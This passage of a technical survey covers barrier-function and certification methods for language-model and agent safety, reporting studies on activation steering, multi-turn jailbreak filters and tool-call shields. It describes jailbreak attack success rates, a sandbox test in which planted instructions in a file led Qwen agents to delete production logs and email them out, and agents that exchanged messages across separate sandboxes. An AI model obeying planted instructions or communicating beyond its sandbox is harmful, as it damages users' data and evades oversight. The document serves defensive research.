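The same distinction applies to barriers on a language model's text embeddings or hidden activations. A certifier with restart access can look for transcripts with nearly identical encodings and compare what the agent does next. A clear difference would show that the encoding omits something important, but finding no difference would be only weak evidence that it doesn't.

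## Barrier functions trained on language models

Several research groups have applied barrier functions to language models or to mathematical idealisations of them. Most of them use a control barrier function. A barrier certificate describes a system that runs without interference, whereas a control barrier function determines when and how a controller must intervene. The sign is usually reversed as well, so that the function b is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. The controller must ensure that

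db/dt ≥ −α·b,

where α is a positive constant. The closer b is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so a state that starts in the safe region never leaves it.

This condition contains no expectation, drift allowance or horizon, so a proof based on it shows that the state never leaves the safe region. This is a stronger guarantee than a risk bound ρ with a confidence level, but so far it holds only for simplified models of how a language model behaves.

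### Steering hidden activations

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) present BarrierSteer, which changes a language model's hidden activations while the model is writing. They take responses labeled safe or unsafe and record the activations at one layer for every token. They train a small neural network b to output at least zero for activations from safe responses and a negative value for those from unsafe ones. Every token gets the label of its whole response, so the harmless opening words of an unsafe response count as unsafe.

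The training loss penalises only wrong classifications. Unlike the loss for a neural barrier certificate, it has no term for how b changes from one step to the next. The control condition applies only when the model is running.

Let xₜ be the activations at token t. If b(xₜ) is negative, BarrierSteer looks for the step u that is closest to the model's own step, xₜ − xₜ₋₁, and satisfies

∇b(xₜ)·u + α·b(xₜ) ≥ 0.

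The gradient ∇b points in the direction in which b rises fastest. BarrierSteer replaces xₜ with xₜ₋₁ + u, and the model continues from there. With a single barrier, the solution is the model's own step plus just enough of the gradient to meet the condition. If b is roughly linear between the two tokens, a correction changes its value to about

b(xₜ₋₁) − α·b(xₜ).

Suppose b falls from 0.2 to −0.3 in one token and α is 0.01, the default. The correction brings b back to about 0.203, which cancels the move across the boundary. If b was already −0.2 at the previous token, the correction only brings it to about −0.197, barely above its previous value.

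Tran and colleagues can also combine several barriers, such as one for violence and one for privacy, into

B(x) = −(1/κ)·ln(e^(−κb₁(x)) + … + e^(−κb_K(x))),

where κ is a positive constant. If B is at least zero, the sum is at most 1. Each term is then also at most 1, so every individual barrier is at least zero.

Their theorem states that the corrected step satisfies the control condition for B. Under their assumptions, a state in the safe region stays there locally, and a state outside approaches it exponentially. With α = 0.01, B's distance below zero would halve about every 69 tokens. The main assumption is that the controller can freely choose each step of the activations. In a real model, the next activations depend on the token the model samples and on all the earlier text, so the theorem doesn't establish that those activations will be in the safe region.

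### Measured effects of steering

Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, using nine attack methods. They tested the barriers on 80 other requests with the same nine methods and with an adaptive attack not used in training. A classifier judged whether the responses were harmful. The table shows percentages without and with BarrierSteer.

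| Model | Success of nine familiar attacks | Success of the adaptive attack | Refusal of harmless requests | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

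Familiar attacks almost never succeeded with BarrierSteer. The adaptive attack still succeeded about half the time on Gemma, with a standard deviation of 23 points between repetitions. Most of the table supports Tran and colleagues' conclusion that BarrierSteer preserves the models' usefulness, but Qwen2 solved only about half as many mathematics problems as before. Three other steering methods harmed that model about as much, so the barrier may not be the cause.

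Stronger steering helps against the adaptive attack but makes the model less useful. On Qwen2, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the attack's success rate from 24.8% to 2.7%. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 29% to 77% and lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 55.7% to 37.8%.

In a second experiment, Tran and colleagues tested whether separately trained barriers work together. They trained one barrier for each of 14 categories of harm, using 320 prompts per category, and tested Qwen2 on another 80 per category. Without steering, 22.77% of its responses were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.74% on average across all categories, and the 14 combined reduced it to 0.86% (about 10 of 1,120 responses). When they replaced the neural barriers with linear probes, which can separate safe from unsafe activations only with a flat boundary, the combined rate was 2.89%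 (about 32 responses).

The curved boundary therefore seems to help. Tran and colleagues also tested older methods that push the activations in a fixed direction, using the same barrier only to decide when to push. These methods were still much weaker than BarrierSteer, which suggests that the form of the correction also matters.

All of these are rates measured on particular sets of prompts. Tran and colleagues say that their guarantees depend on the barriers having learned the right safety property, and that they don't provide "strict worst-case guarantees for generated text". BarrierSteer needs access to the activations, so a certifier who can only reach a model through an endpoint cannot use it.

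### A barrier for whole conversations

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, built a barrier that needs only the text of a conversation. It is meant to stop users who lead a model towards a harmful answer over several turns. A standard embedding model converts each user message into a vector uₖ, and a neural network f updates a summary of the conversation:

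xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ).

During training, a second network predicts the embedding of the model's reply from this summary, which forces the summary to reflect where the conversation is going. A third network estimates how harmful the reply to the next message would be, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its score is the probability of a 5, the only unsafe rating, minus the probability of the most likely safe rating. The filter blocks the message if this score plus a threshold η is zero or more.

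According to these equations, the summary never includes the deployed model's actual replies, so the same messages get the same scores whichever model is answering. The filter is therefore easy to move from one model to another, but it can't detect that a particular model has started to give harmful details.

Under the theorem, a conversation stays safe if the score plus η is negative for every reasonable message a user could send next, both now and after the next turn. The proof treats a predicted safe rating as an actual safe rating, without allowing for prediction errors. It also requires a maximum over all possible messages, which nobody can compute, so Hu and colleagues assume for training that the attack methods supply the worst ones. In use, the filter checks only the message that arrives. It is a classifier with a memory of the conversation, and the theorem gives little assurance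 beyond the filter's measured accuracy.

Hu and colleagues trained the networks on 5,327 attack conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, of which 2,254 had succeeded, and tested the filter on 200 other harmful requests. With η = 0.001, the filter reduced the success rate of one attack method on GPT-4o, which was not in the training data, from 60.0% to 3.5%. The rates for two other methods fell from 56.5% to 26.0% and from 72.5% to 32.5%.

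The threshold has a large effect. With η = 0, the same three attacks succeeded in 21.0%, 48.5% and 64.5% of cases. But raising η from 0 to 0.001 also cut GPT-4o's score on the general knowledge test from 85.1% to 62.7%, because a blocked question counts as a wrong answer. So more than a fifth of the test questions were ones that GPT-4o answered correctly but whose scores lie within 0.001 of the boundary, on a scale from −1 to 1. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to general knowledge questions that came without context and that the filter had not seen in training. The effect was much smaller in ordinary conversations, where GPT-4o's rate of refusing harmless requests rose from 0.4% to 2.6%.

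### An independent test of the dialogue barrier

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) tested the released version of this filter on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although the filter had been trained on GPT-3.5-turbo's conversations. The test used 120 harmful requests, seven attack methods and a threshold of zero. Hu and colleagues had used two of the seven methods, ActorAttack and Crescendo, to train the filter.

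| Attack method | In the filter's training data | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | yes | 45.0% | 7.5% |
| Crescendo | yes | 74.2% | 60.0% |
| ICON | no | 86.7% | 7.5% |
| AMA | no | 48.3% | 31.7% |
| FITD | no | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| X-Teaming | no | 90.8% | 85.8% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | no | 98.3% | 87.4% |
| Average | | 74.9% | 50.6% |

These results agree well with the original ones on the two attack methods that both studies tested. Hu and colleagues had tested an older Llama model at the same threshold, and the filter stopped 72% of the ActorAttack attempts and 20% of the Crescendo attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Miah and colleagues report 83% and 19%. The new test also shows how much the earlier measurements depend on the choice of attack and threshold.

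The filter's results varied widely across unfamiliar attack methods. It prevented more than 90% of the ICON attacks that succeeded without it, but only six of 109 for X-Teaming and eight of 97 for FITD, and those two small reductions could be due to chance. The average of 50.6% is therefore a poor predictor of performance on any one method, and a deployer can't assume that the filter will stop a new attack as well as it stopped ICON.

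Miah and colleagues developed a competing defence, so they have a stake in the results. They train a language model to reason about the user's intentions before it answers, and report an average success rate of 14.5% for the same seven attacks. They had used five of these attacks to produce training data for their defence.

### Controlling only the first token

Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, prove a more general result, but for an idealised model. Each layer of a language model updates the vector that represents each token. Silvestre and colleagues treat depth through the layers as continuous time, so every token's vector moves along a smooth path. The final position of the last token's vector determines the next token the model writes. They assume that a controller can move the first token's vector freely, while the others follow the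 model's own equations.

A classifier gives the last token's vector a toxicity score, and the margin m is a fixed threshold minus this score. The controller has to keep m at or above zero. Moving the first token doesn't immediately move the last one. It changes what the last token receives through attention (the mechanism by which tokens influence one another), and therefore the last token's velocity. For this reason, Silvestre and colleagues work with

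m₁ = dm/dt + α(m),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. As long as m₁ stays at or above zero, m can't cross zero, and the controller can influence the rate of change of m₁ directly.

m₁ can always be pushed upwards if two conditions hold. The toxicity score must not be flat at the last token's position, and the first token must be able to change the last token's velocity in every direction. The proof requires the first condition only outside the interior of the safe set, because m₁ is already positive in the interior. The second condition holds if the determinant of a certain matrix is nonzero. This determinant is a real-analytic function of the model's attention weights and is nonzero for one simple choice of weights, so it can be zero only on a set of measure zero. The second condition therefore holds for almost every choice of weights, and almost any smooth score can serve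 as a barrier.

The technical sense of "almost every" is a weaker guarantee here than it sounds, because the exceptional weights may differ for every position of the tokens. Someone would therefore have to check a given trained model over the whole region that its tokens visit. The proof also sets no limit on how strongly the controller may act. In each attention head, the first token's influence is proportional to the last token's attention weight on it, so the controller may need to make a very large correction if these weights are all near zero. Silvestre and colleagues leave the design of a controller to others and report no experiments.

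### A filter that keeps its distance from the boundary

A state can satisfy this guarantee while staying arbitrarily close to the toxicity threshold, where a small error could push it across. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, therefore add a barrier Lyapunov function, which grows without limit as the margin m approaches a chosen minimum ε. One version is

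V(m) = ln(m/(m − ε)).

With ε = 0.1, V is about 0.4 at m = 0.3, 2.4 at m = 0.11 and 4.6 at m = 0.101. The controller has to bring V down whenever m is below a target level. Singh and colleagues prove that m then never falls below the smaller of this target and m's starting value. The proof requires that m isn't falling too fast at the start and that the tokens stay in a region where the first token has enough influence.

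The proof requires a smooth classifier, and many real ones are not smooth. The extra distance allows the proof to use a smooth substitute. If the substitute never differs from the real classifier by more than η, and η is smaller than ε, the real classifier still has a margin of at least ε − η.

Singh and colleagues simulated a transformer with two tokens moving on a circle. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the threshold was 0.34 with the new filter, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary control barrier function. No run crossed the threshold, but two runs (1.3%) fell below ε, which the theorem rules out. Singh and colleagues consider it plausible that this happened because the theorem assumes a controller that acts continuously, while the simulated one acts at intervals. The new filter used about 56 times as much control effort as the ordinary barrier function.

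The paper is unusually clear about the scope of its result. Its model leaves out separate layers, rounding, causal masking (which stops tokens from reading later ones) and the random choice of tokens. Its conclusion states that "nothing is claimed for deployed language models".

### Correcting an agent's actions

Blocking or refusing an action is not always safe. For example, a driving system that stops responding on a motorway may cause an accident. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore train a guardrail that replaces risky actions with safer ones. They use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and the guardrail works on the model's internal representation of the world. They report that in simulated driving and online shopping, the guardrail reliably steered language-model agents away from collisions and bankruptcy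 while preserving task performance.

Of all this work, the guardrail study comes closest to certifying an agent, because it concerns the consequences of a sequence of actions. A simulator can also record a collision or a bankruptcy without anyone having to interpret text. But the evidence comes from simulations, and the guardrail still relies on a learned representation that may leave out something important.

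### From hidden states to the meaning of text

Suppose one of these theorems held exactly for a real language model, and the activations never left the region where b is at least zero. Whether the text is harmless would still depend on whether that region contains only harmless text. In general,

P(harmful text) ≤ P(the state leaves the safe region) + P(harmful text although the state stays in it).

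The theorems address only the first term. The second term is a classifier's error rate, which someone has to measure, like the miss rate of a classifier that defines the unsafe set. If the second term is 1%, the bound can't be lower than 1%, even with a perfect proof about hidden states.

The first-token result holds for almost any smooth score, including one that measures politeness or nothing meaningful at all. Its proof can't contain any information about toxicity, so all of that information has to come from the classifier's training data.

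Steering may also make the classifier less accurate. Tran and colleagues train their barriers on activations that the model produced without steering, but steering creates new activations by moving existing ones just far enough to change the barrier's value. The barrier may classify the new activations as safe while the model still writes much the same answer. The adaptive attack succeeded in 53% of cases on Gemma with BarrierSteer active, so either the barrier misclassified the activations or the corrections failed to keep them in the safe region. The published success rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

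The labels come from imperfect judges too. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o both to label their training conversations and to decide whether the test attacks succeeded. A kind of harm that GPT-4o consistently overlooks would be missing from both the training labels and the reported failures.

For an agent, even a correct reading of the text may not be enough to identify harm, because harm can depend on facts about the world that are missing from the transcript and therefore from the activations.

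These filters can still be part of a certified agent. A certifier can treat the language model and its filter as a single policy, define the unsafe set by the tool calls the agent executes, and estimate the risk from runs with the filter on. The filter then does not need its own theorem, because any harm it fails to prevent appears in the data. If the developer retrains the filter or changes its threshold, the policy changes and the certifier needs new runs.

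## Certifying an agent from its tool-call logs

If harm consists of executed tool calls and the abstract state is a list of true-or-false facts, an agent's ordinary logs contain the data for a certificate, because every logged step records a state, a call and the state that followed. With finitely many states, a short calculation produces the best possible barrier, so a certifier doesn't have to search among polynomials or train a network.

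### The probability of harm as a barrier

Let Vₖ(s) be the probability that an agent in state s reaches the unsafe set U within k more steps. V₀ is 1 in U and 0 everywhere else. For k ≥ 1, Vₖ is still 1 in U, and in every other state it is an average over the possible next states:

Vₖ(s) = Σₛ′ p(s′ | s) · Vₖ₋₁(s′).

The calculation starts at the horizon and works backwards. After T rounds, the value at the starting state is the exact probability of harm. The table gives some values for the made-up agent with production credentials, in the version that never finishes its task. For example, with two steps left and no credentials, the agent has a 1% chance of obtaining them and then a 0.5% chance of deleting data, so the probability of harm is 0.005%.

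| Steps left | Risk without credentials | Risk with credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 0.005% | 0.75% |
| 3 | 0.012% | 0.87% |
| 10 | 0.078% | 1.05% |
| 50 | 0.47% | 1.43% |

These values form a time-varying barrier, which at step t is V with T − t steps left. The barrier equals 1 on the unsafe set. Outside that set, its expected value after the next step equals its current value, so the drift allowance is zero. For a 50-step run, the bound is 0.47%, which is also the true probability.

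No other barrier can give a lower bound. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, prove this by induction for a general class of barriers. In the simplest case, take a barrier B with drift allowance c, scaled so that its level on the unsafe set is 1. The claim is that Vₖ(s) ≤ B(s) + kc. It holds for k = 0, because B is at least 1 in U and at least 0 elsewhere. If it holds for k − 1, then for any state outside U

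Vₖ(s) ≤ E[B(next state)] + (k − 1)c ≤ B(s) + kc.

This gives the familiar bound without Ville's inequality.

Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, identify the constant drift allowance as a main reason barrier bounds are loose. The allowance must cover the state where the barrier is expected to rise most, and the bound adds it at every step, whatever state the system is in. In their example, a number starts between −0.25 and 0.25, moves at random with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step, and becomes unsafe outside the interval from −1 to 1. A polynomial barrier guarantees safety over ten steps with a probability of at least 82.75%, while the true probability is about 99%. A barrier that is 1 on the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere guarantees nothing, because a number at the edge of the interval has about a one-half chance of leaving it at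 the next step. The allowance must therefore be about one half, and over ten steps it adds up to far more than 100%.

For the made-up agent, an ordinary barrier with values of 0, 0.0097 and 1 for the three states and c = 0.000097 gives a bound of 0.49%. The original barrier gave a higher bound, 1.5%, mostly because its function was poorly chosen.

*Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) relaxes the equation for the exact probability into conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, so every true bound has a proof of this kind. When the state space is too large to list, reinforcement learning can estimate related value functions. Abate and colleagues prove that, with suitable rewards, such a function yields a supermartingale certificate, but only for requirements that the policy meets with probability one.

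Computing time is rarely a problem for a list of facts. With ten facts, a horizon of 50 calls takes at most about 52 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. Obtaining the probabilities is harder. A certifier can estimate p(s′ | s), which describes one agent in one environment, or P(s′ | s, a), which describes only how the environment responds to each call.

### Certifying one agent's policy

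*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates p(s′ | s) from an agent's runs and uses it to monitor later runs. It is the current version of Pro2Guard, the system with the rule about forks in microwaves. Its main example is now a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The state records whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. In the training runs, the agent made 184 moves from the kitchen with the stove off and turned the stove on in 31 of them, so the estimated probability of turning it on is 16.85%.

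During a run, ProbGuard looks up the current state and computes the probability of staying safe from there. Suppose the agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and this probability is 86%. With a threshold of 90%, ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt that names the rule, the current state and the predicted risk. This version doesn't block any action, so the agent may ignore the warning. Another version ends the run.

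In the table for the made-up agent, the probability of staying safe at the start of a 50-step run is 99.53% without credentials and 98.57% with them. A monitor with a 99% threshold would therefore intervene as soon as the agent held credentials, before it had tried to delete anything.

Training runs may contain no example of a dangerous transition. ProbGuard therefore adds one imaginary observation of every transition that an expert considers possible. If a state has three possible successors and the runs contain 30 moves from it, a successor that never occurred gets a probability of 1/33, or 3%. This prevents the monitor from treating unseen harm as impossible, but the 3% reflects the number of training runs more than the agent's behavior.

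Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. They learned a separate chain for each task from 30 runs.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| End the run | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| End the run | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| End the run | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| End the run | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
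| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The paper reports its main results relative to the agent without a monitor. Ending runs at the strictest threshold cut unsafe outcomes by 93.6%, from 40.63% to 2.60%, but left only about 17.5% of the original completions. With warnings, unsafe outcomes fell by 65.37%, to about one run in seven, and the agent kept 80.4% of its completions.

Ending runs at random would reduce unsafe outcomes and completions by the same proportion, so it is a useful baseline. At a threshold of 0.3, 72% of the unsafe outcomes and 82% of the completions remained, which is only slightly better than random. At 0.9, 6% of the unsafe outcomes and 18% of the completions remained. Warnings did much better, leaving 35% of the unsafe outcomes and 80% of the completions, probably because a warned agent can still find a safe way to finish the task.

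A strict threshold can also inflate a monitor's apparent warning time. In driving simulations without a language model, Wang and colleagues report warnings up to 38.66 seconds before a violation, but they used a threshold of 0.7, at which the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run. At 0.3, which caused no false alarms, the earliest warning came 15.84 seconds before a violation.

### What ProbGuard's statistical bound covers

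ProbGuard comes with a theorem that, with enough runs, the learned chain's predicted probability of staying safe differs from the true one by at most a chosen error ε, with confidence 1 − β. The number of runs needed depends on how strongly a small error in one transition can affect the final probability. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 runs each. The experiments used 30, and Wang and colleagues state that they aimed to test the monitor's usefulness rather than to certify the chains.

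An error of 0.1 would also be too large for most certificates, since the true chance of staying safe could be anywhere from 76% to 96% when the estimate is 86%. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take roughly a hundred times as many runs.

The theorem assumes that the abstract state is Markov, and Wang and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover errors from a poor choice of facts. The theorem also describes the agent as it behaved in the training runs. A warning changes the agent's prompt and may change its policy, so the predicted probability no longer applies. The 14.07% in the table is therefore a measured rate for these tasks, and more training runs wouldn't let the theorem turn it into a certified bound.

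### Certifying the interface

Baheri and Wei estimate only how the environment responds to tool calls. Between the policy and the environment they place a filter, called a shield, that lets through only the actions permitted in the current abstract state. The HALT action, which hands control to a human and ends the run, is always permitted.

The certificate covers every policy that could operate behind the shield. If the environment's probabilities were known, the highest possible risk would be

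Vₖ(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the maximum runs over the permitted actions. A language model may use the whole transcript, choose at random or deliberately try to cause harm, but it can't do worse than a policy that always picks the most dangerous permitted action. A developer can therefore replace the model without recomputing the certificate. Baheri and Wei don't claim this property as new, because any shield of this kind has it. Their contribution is to certify such a shield from ordinary logs.

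Besides the Markov assumption, the method also requires that harm be permanent, which a flag in the abstract state can ensure, and that HALT be safe in every state where no harm has occurred. HALT may be unsafe partway through a database migration, for example.

The environment must also respond to a call in the same way whichever policy makes it. A file system meets this condition as long as the action or the state includes every argument that matters. A colleague who receives a request may not, because a more persuasive model can get a different answer with the same "send message" tool. The same problem arises with a tool that runs scripts, since two models may write very different scripts. In such cases, a certificate based on one model's logs may be false for another model.

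### A fixed number of observations per call

Failure rates estimated from ordinary logs can be biased, because how often an agent makes a call may depend on how earlier calls turned out. Suppose a call fails half the time, and the agent never tries it again after the first failure. Each log then contains one failure among N calls, and the observed failure rate, 1/N, averages 69% across logs instead of 50%. Standard formulas for independent samples assume that the sample size doesn't depend on the outcomes.

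Baheri and Wei avoid this by choosing a number n for every state-action pair before they look at the logs. They then use only the first n outcomes of each pair. In the example, using only the first outcome from each log would bring the average back to 50%. If a pair has fewer than n outcomes, they treat its probabilities as completely unknown, so too little data can make the bound loose but not false.

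The certifier also has to supply a list of every state that could follow each call. For a pair with m possible outcomes, the confidence set contains all probability distributions on this list within L1 distance r of the observed frequencies. For n independent observations, the probability that the true distribution is farther away than r is at most (2ᵐ − 2) · e^(−nr²/2), and Baheri and Wei prove that this also holds for their fixed number of logged outcomes. If there are R pairs, each may fail with probability β/R. Solving for r gives

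r = √((2/n) · ln((2ᵐ − 2) · R/β)).

All R confidence sets then contain the true probabilities at the same time, with confidence 1 − β. If the certifier has declared that only one outcome is possible, the radius is zero and no data are needed.

The final calculation adds a second worst case to the backward recursion:

Vₖ(s) = maxₐ max_q Σₛ′ q(s′) · Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where q can be any distribution in the confidence set for s and a. Finding the worst q is easy. It moves up to r/2 of the probability from the least dangerous outcomes to the most dangerous one. Suppose a call led to a state with 1% remaining risk in 90% of cases and to a state with 20% remaining risk in the other 10%. The estimated risk is 2.9%. With r = 0.064, the worst case moves 0.032 of the probability to the riskier state, and the risk becomes 3.5%.

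If the confidence sets contain the true probabilities, the resulting V is a barrier with zero drift for every policy behind the shield. This holds for every shield, so the certifier may choose the shield after seeing the logs. On the grid, Baheri and Wei start with all actions permitted and remove them one at a time. They prefer removals that reduce the risk most while hindering a goal-directed agent little, and stop when the bound is within the risk budget. A shield that allows only HALT has zero risk, so a permitted shield always exists, but the HALT-only shield prevents all work.

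### The number of samples for a small risk

The radius limits how small a risk the method can certify. Take 4,000 observations per pair, two possible outcomes, 96 pairs and β = 0.05. Then

r = √((2/4,000) · ln(2 × 96/0.05)) = √(0.0005 × 8.25) ≈ 0.064.

If one of the two outcomes is harm and it never occurred in the 4,000 observations, its worst-case probability is still r/2, or 3.2%. If an agent could make this call ten times in a run, the certified bound on its probability of causing harm would be about 28%.

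To certify a one-step risk of one in a million, r/2 has to be at most 0.000001 even if harm never occurs. The required number of observations is

n = 2 · 8.25/(0.000002)² ≈ 4.1 × 10¹²,

or about 4 trillion for a single call in a single state. A thousand sandboxes that each made one call per second would need about 130 years. At one cent per call, the cost would be $41 billion.

Part of this comes from the inequality, which doesn't account for the small variance of rare events. A bound designed for calls with no observed failures would need about 7.6 million observations at the same confidence. For irreversible calls, it is usually simpler to have the shield forbid the call in states where it could cause harm, which removes the risk without having to measure it.

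### Tests in an environment with known probabilities

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on their 7 × 7 grid, where they could compute the true risk. The central 3 × 3 block is unsafe, the start and the goal are in opposite corners, and a run lasts 16 moves. Without a shield, the worst policy enters the block almost every time. A shield built from 12,000 logged runs with a risk budget of 10% had a certified risk of 7.2%, while the exact worst-case risk was 0.9%. An adversary that always chose the most dangerous permitted move caused harm in 1.0% of 40,000 runs. For both a competent policy and a random one, the harm rate was zero to three decimal places.

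More data would tighten this certificate. For the same shield, the bound falls from 18.9% with 3,000 runs to 2.3% with 120,000. Discarding the surplus observations makes the shield more restrictive. It forbids 50.5% of the state–action pairs, but would need to forbid only 25.5% if it could use all the data.

To check the stated confidence, Baheri and Wei drew 100 independent data sets at each of two sizes and built a new shield from each.

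| Logged runs per data set | Data sets with a true bound | Average certified risk | Average true worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 100 of 100 | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| 12,000 | 100 of 100 | 7.4% | 0.8% |

This is good evidence that the proof and the code are correct, but the grid satisfies all the assumptions by construction. The true risk rises with more data because a tighter estimate lets the shield permit more actions within the same budget.

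### Five shields built from the same logs

The file-system sandbox is closer to a real agent. The agent's task is to change a file in production after getting confirmation. It can cause harm in two ways. It can give itself write access to production before confirmation and then write or delete there, or it can delete files elsewhere and then send data out. Baheri and Wei logged 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that does neither. They built five kinds of shield from these logs and averaged the results over 200 repetitions.

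| Method | Certified risk | Harm caused by an adversary | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the estimated probabilities as exact | 0.00 | 100% | 0.0% |
| Certify only the logged agent's policy | 0.00 | 100% | 0.0% |
| Forbid calls seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian intervals | 0.00 | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's confidence sets | 0.00 | 0% | 4.2% |

A shield that treats the estimates as exact gives every unseen hazard a probability of zero, so it forbids nothing. The certificate for the logged policy is correct, because the scripted agent is safe, but it likewise offers no protection if another agent takes over and behaves differently. Baheri and Wei's method treats an unseen call as completely uncertain and forbids it if an outcome on its list could lead to harm. In this sandbox, it has to forbid only four of the 96 pairs.

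A competent agent completed 99% of its tasks behind each of the five shields, but it never tried to use the forbidden pairs, which make up 80.2% of the total. An agent with a more varied job probably would, so this result doesn't show that forbidding them is harmless.

### Seven agents behind one shield

Baheri and Wei then put seven agents behind a shield built from the scripted agent's logs. The seven were the scripted agent and three Qwen2.5 language models, with each model tested at temperatures 0 and 1. Each agent did 150 runs, and in 39 of them the first file it read contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. If the shield blocked a call, the model could try again, but a fourth consecutive block ended the run. The table covers the five agents for which the paper lists full results.

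| Agent | Unsafe without shield | Unsafe with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield | Blocked proposals per 100 executed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 38.7% | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0.0% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 6.5 |
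| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0.0% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 6.1 |

None of the seven agents caused harm in any of the 1,050 runs with the shield, although one of them had done so in 84.7% of its runs without it. The shield did not lower the success rate of any of the five agents in the table, and the 3B model succeeded much more often with it. This model tends to try changing permissions before asking for confirmation, and when the shield refuses the change, the model often goes back and obtains confirmation. Ending the run at the first refusal would have prevented this recovery. At temperature 0, the smallest model always starts with the forbidden permission change and never completes the task, but with the shield its runs always end safely.

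With the 7B model at temperature 0, the shield blocked only the 39 deletions that the planted instructions had asked for. This is encouraging because the shield worked against an attack that was absent from its training logs. But the sandbox is small, and its six fixed tools gave the models few chances to find ways of causing harm that its designers had overlooked.

### What the lists of outcomes add

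The certified risk of 0.00 in the sandbox suggests that, according to the lists, no sequence of permitted calls can reach harm. The observed frequencies alone couldn't produce a bound this low, because with 4,000 observations, a call that might lead directly to harm adds about 3% even if harm never occurred. If so, the shield's safety depends mostly on what the certifier declared possible, and the logs add little.

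To estimate roughly how much the lists contribute, suppose the certifier listed every state as a possible outcome of every call. There are 18 states: the 16 combinations of the sandbox's four facts, one state for harm, and one for a safe stop. With 4,000 observations, the radius would rise only from 0.064 to 0.100, but even reading a file could then lead straight to harm with a probability of about 5%. A single call would use up the sandbox's whole risk budget, and the task needs several.

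More data could partly replace the lists. Keeping ten calls within a 5% budget would take about 380,000 observations of each permitted call in each state the agent might visit. A widely used agent could log that many observations for its routine calls, but not for its rare ones. At a risk of one in a million, the lists are necessary.

The lists therefore restore part of the missing model of the environment: which transitions are possible, but not how likely each one is. ProbGuard uses similar knowledge when an expert rules out impossible transitions. For a file system or database, an engineer can often derive such a list from the code and permissions, which is far easier than estimating every probability. A list for a web browser or email account would have to cover anything a website or person might do in response.

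Omitting a possible outcome from the list can invalidate the certificate. If deleting a file in some folder can trigger a backup script that overwrites production data, and the list doesn't include this outcome, the worst-case calculation won't include it either. Logs can reveal an omission if the missing outcome occurs, but they can't show that the list is complete. Listing extra outcomes is always safe, so a certifier who is unsure about an outcome should include it and accept a stricter shield.

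The more capable the model, the harder it is to write a complete list of the effects its tool calls can have. The OpenAI agents that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated exchanged messages even though they were in separate sandboxes, so a list that ruled out communication between those sandboxes would have been wrong. Baheri and Wei's certificate covers any choice among the permitted calls, however clever, but only if the calls have no effects beyond the listed ones.

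### When to certify the policy and when the interface

A certificate for the made-up agent's policy can give a bound close to 0.47% over 50 steps, because the agent rarely deletes data even when it could. A certificate for the interface must cover every policy, including one that always deletes data when it can. If the interface lets the agent request credentials and then delete data, the bound is therefore close to 100%. Once a shield forbids deletion, this bound can fall to zero, and it remains valid for the next model.

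Forbidding a call works well if the agent doesn't need it or if the abstract state reliably shows when it is appropriate. In the sandbox, confirmation is a simple fact that software can check. An agent that handles refunds, however, has to judge whether a customer's complaint is justified, because the same payment can be correct or harmful depending on the complaint. There may be no list of simple facts that separates justified complaints from unjustified ones. The shield would then have to forbid many legitimate refunds or leave a high worst-case risk, while a policy certificate could measure how often the agent decides wrongly.

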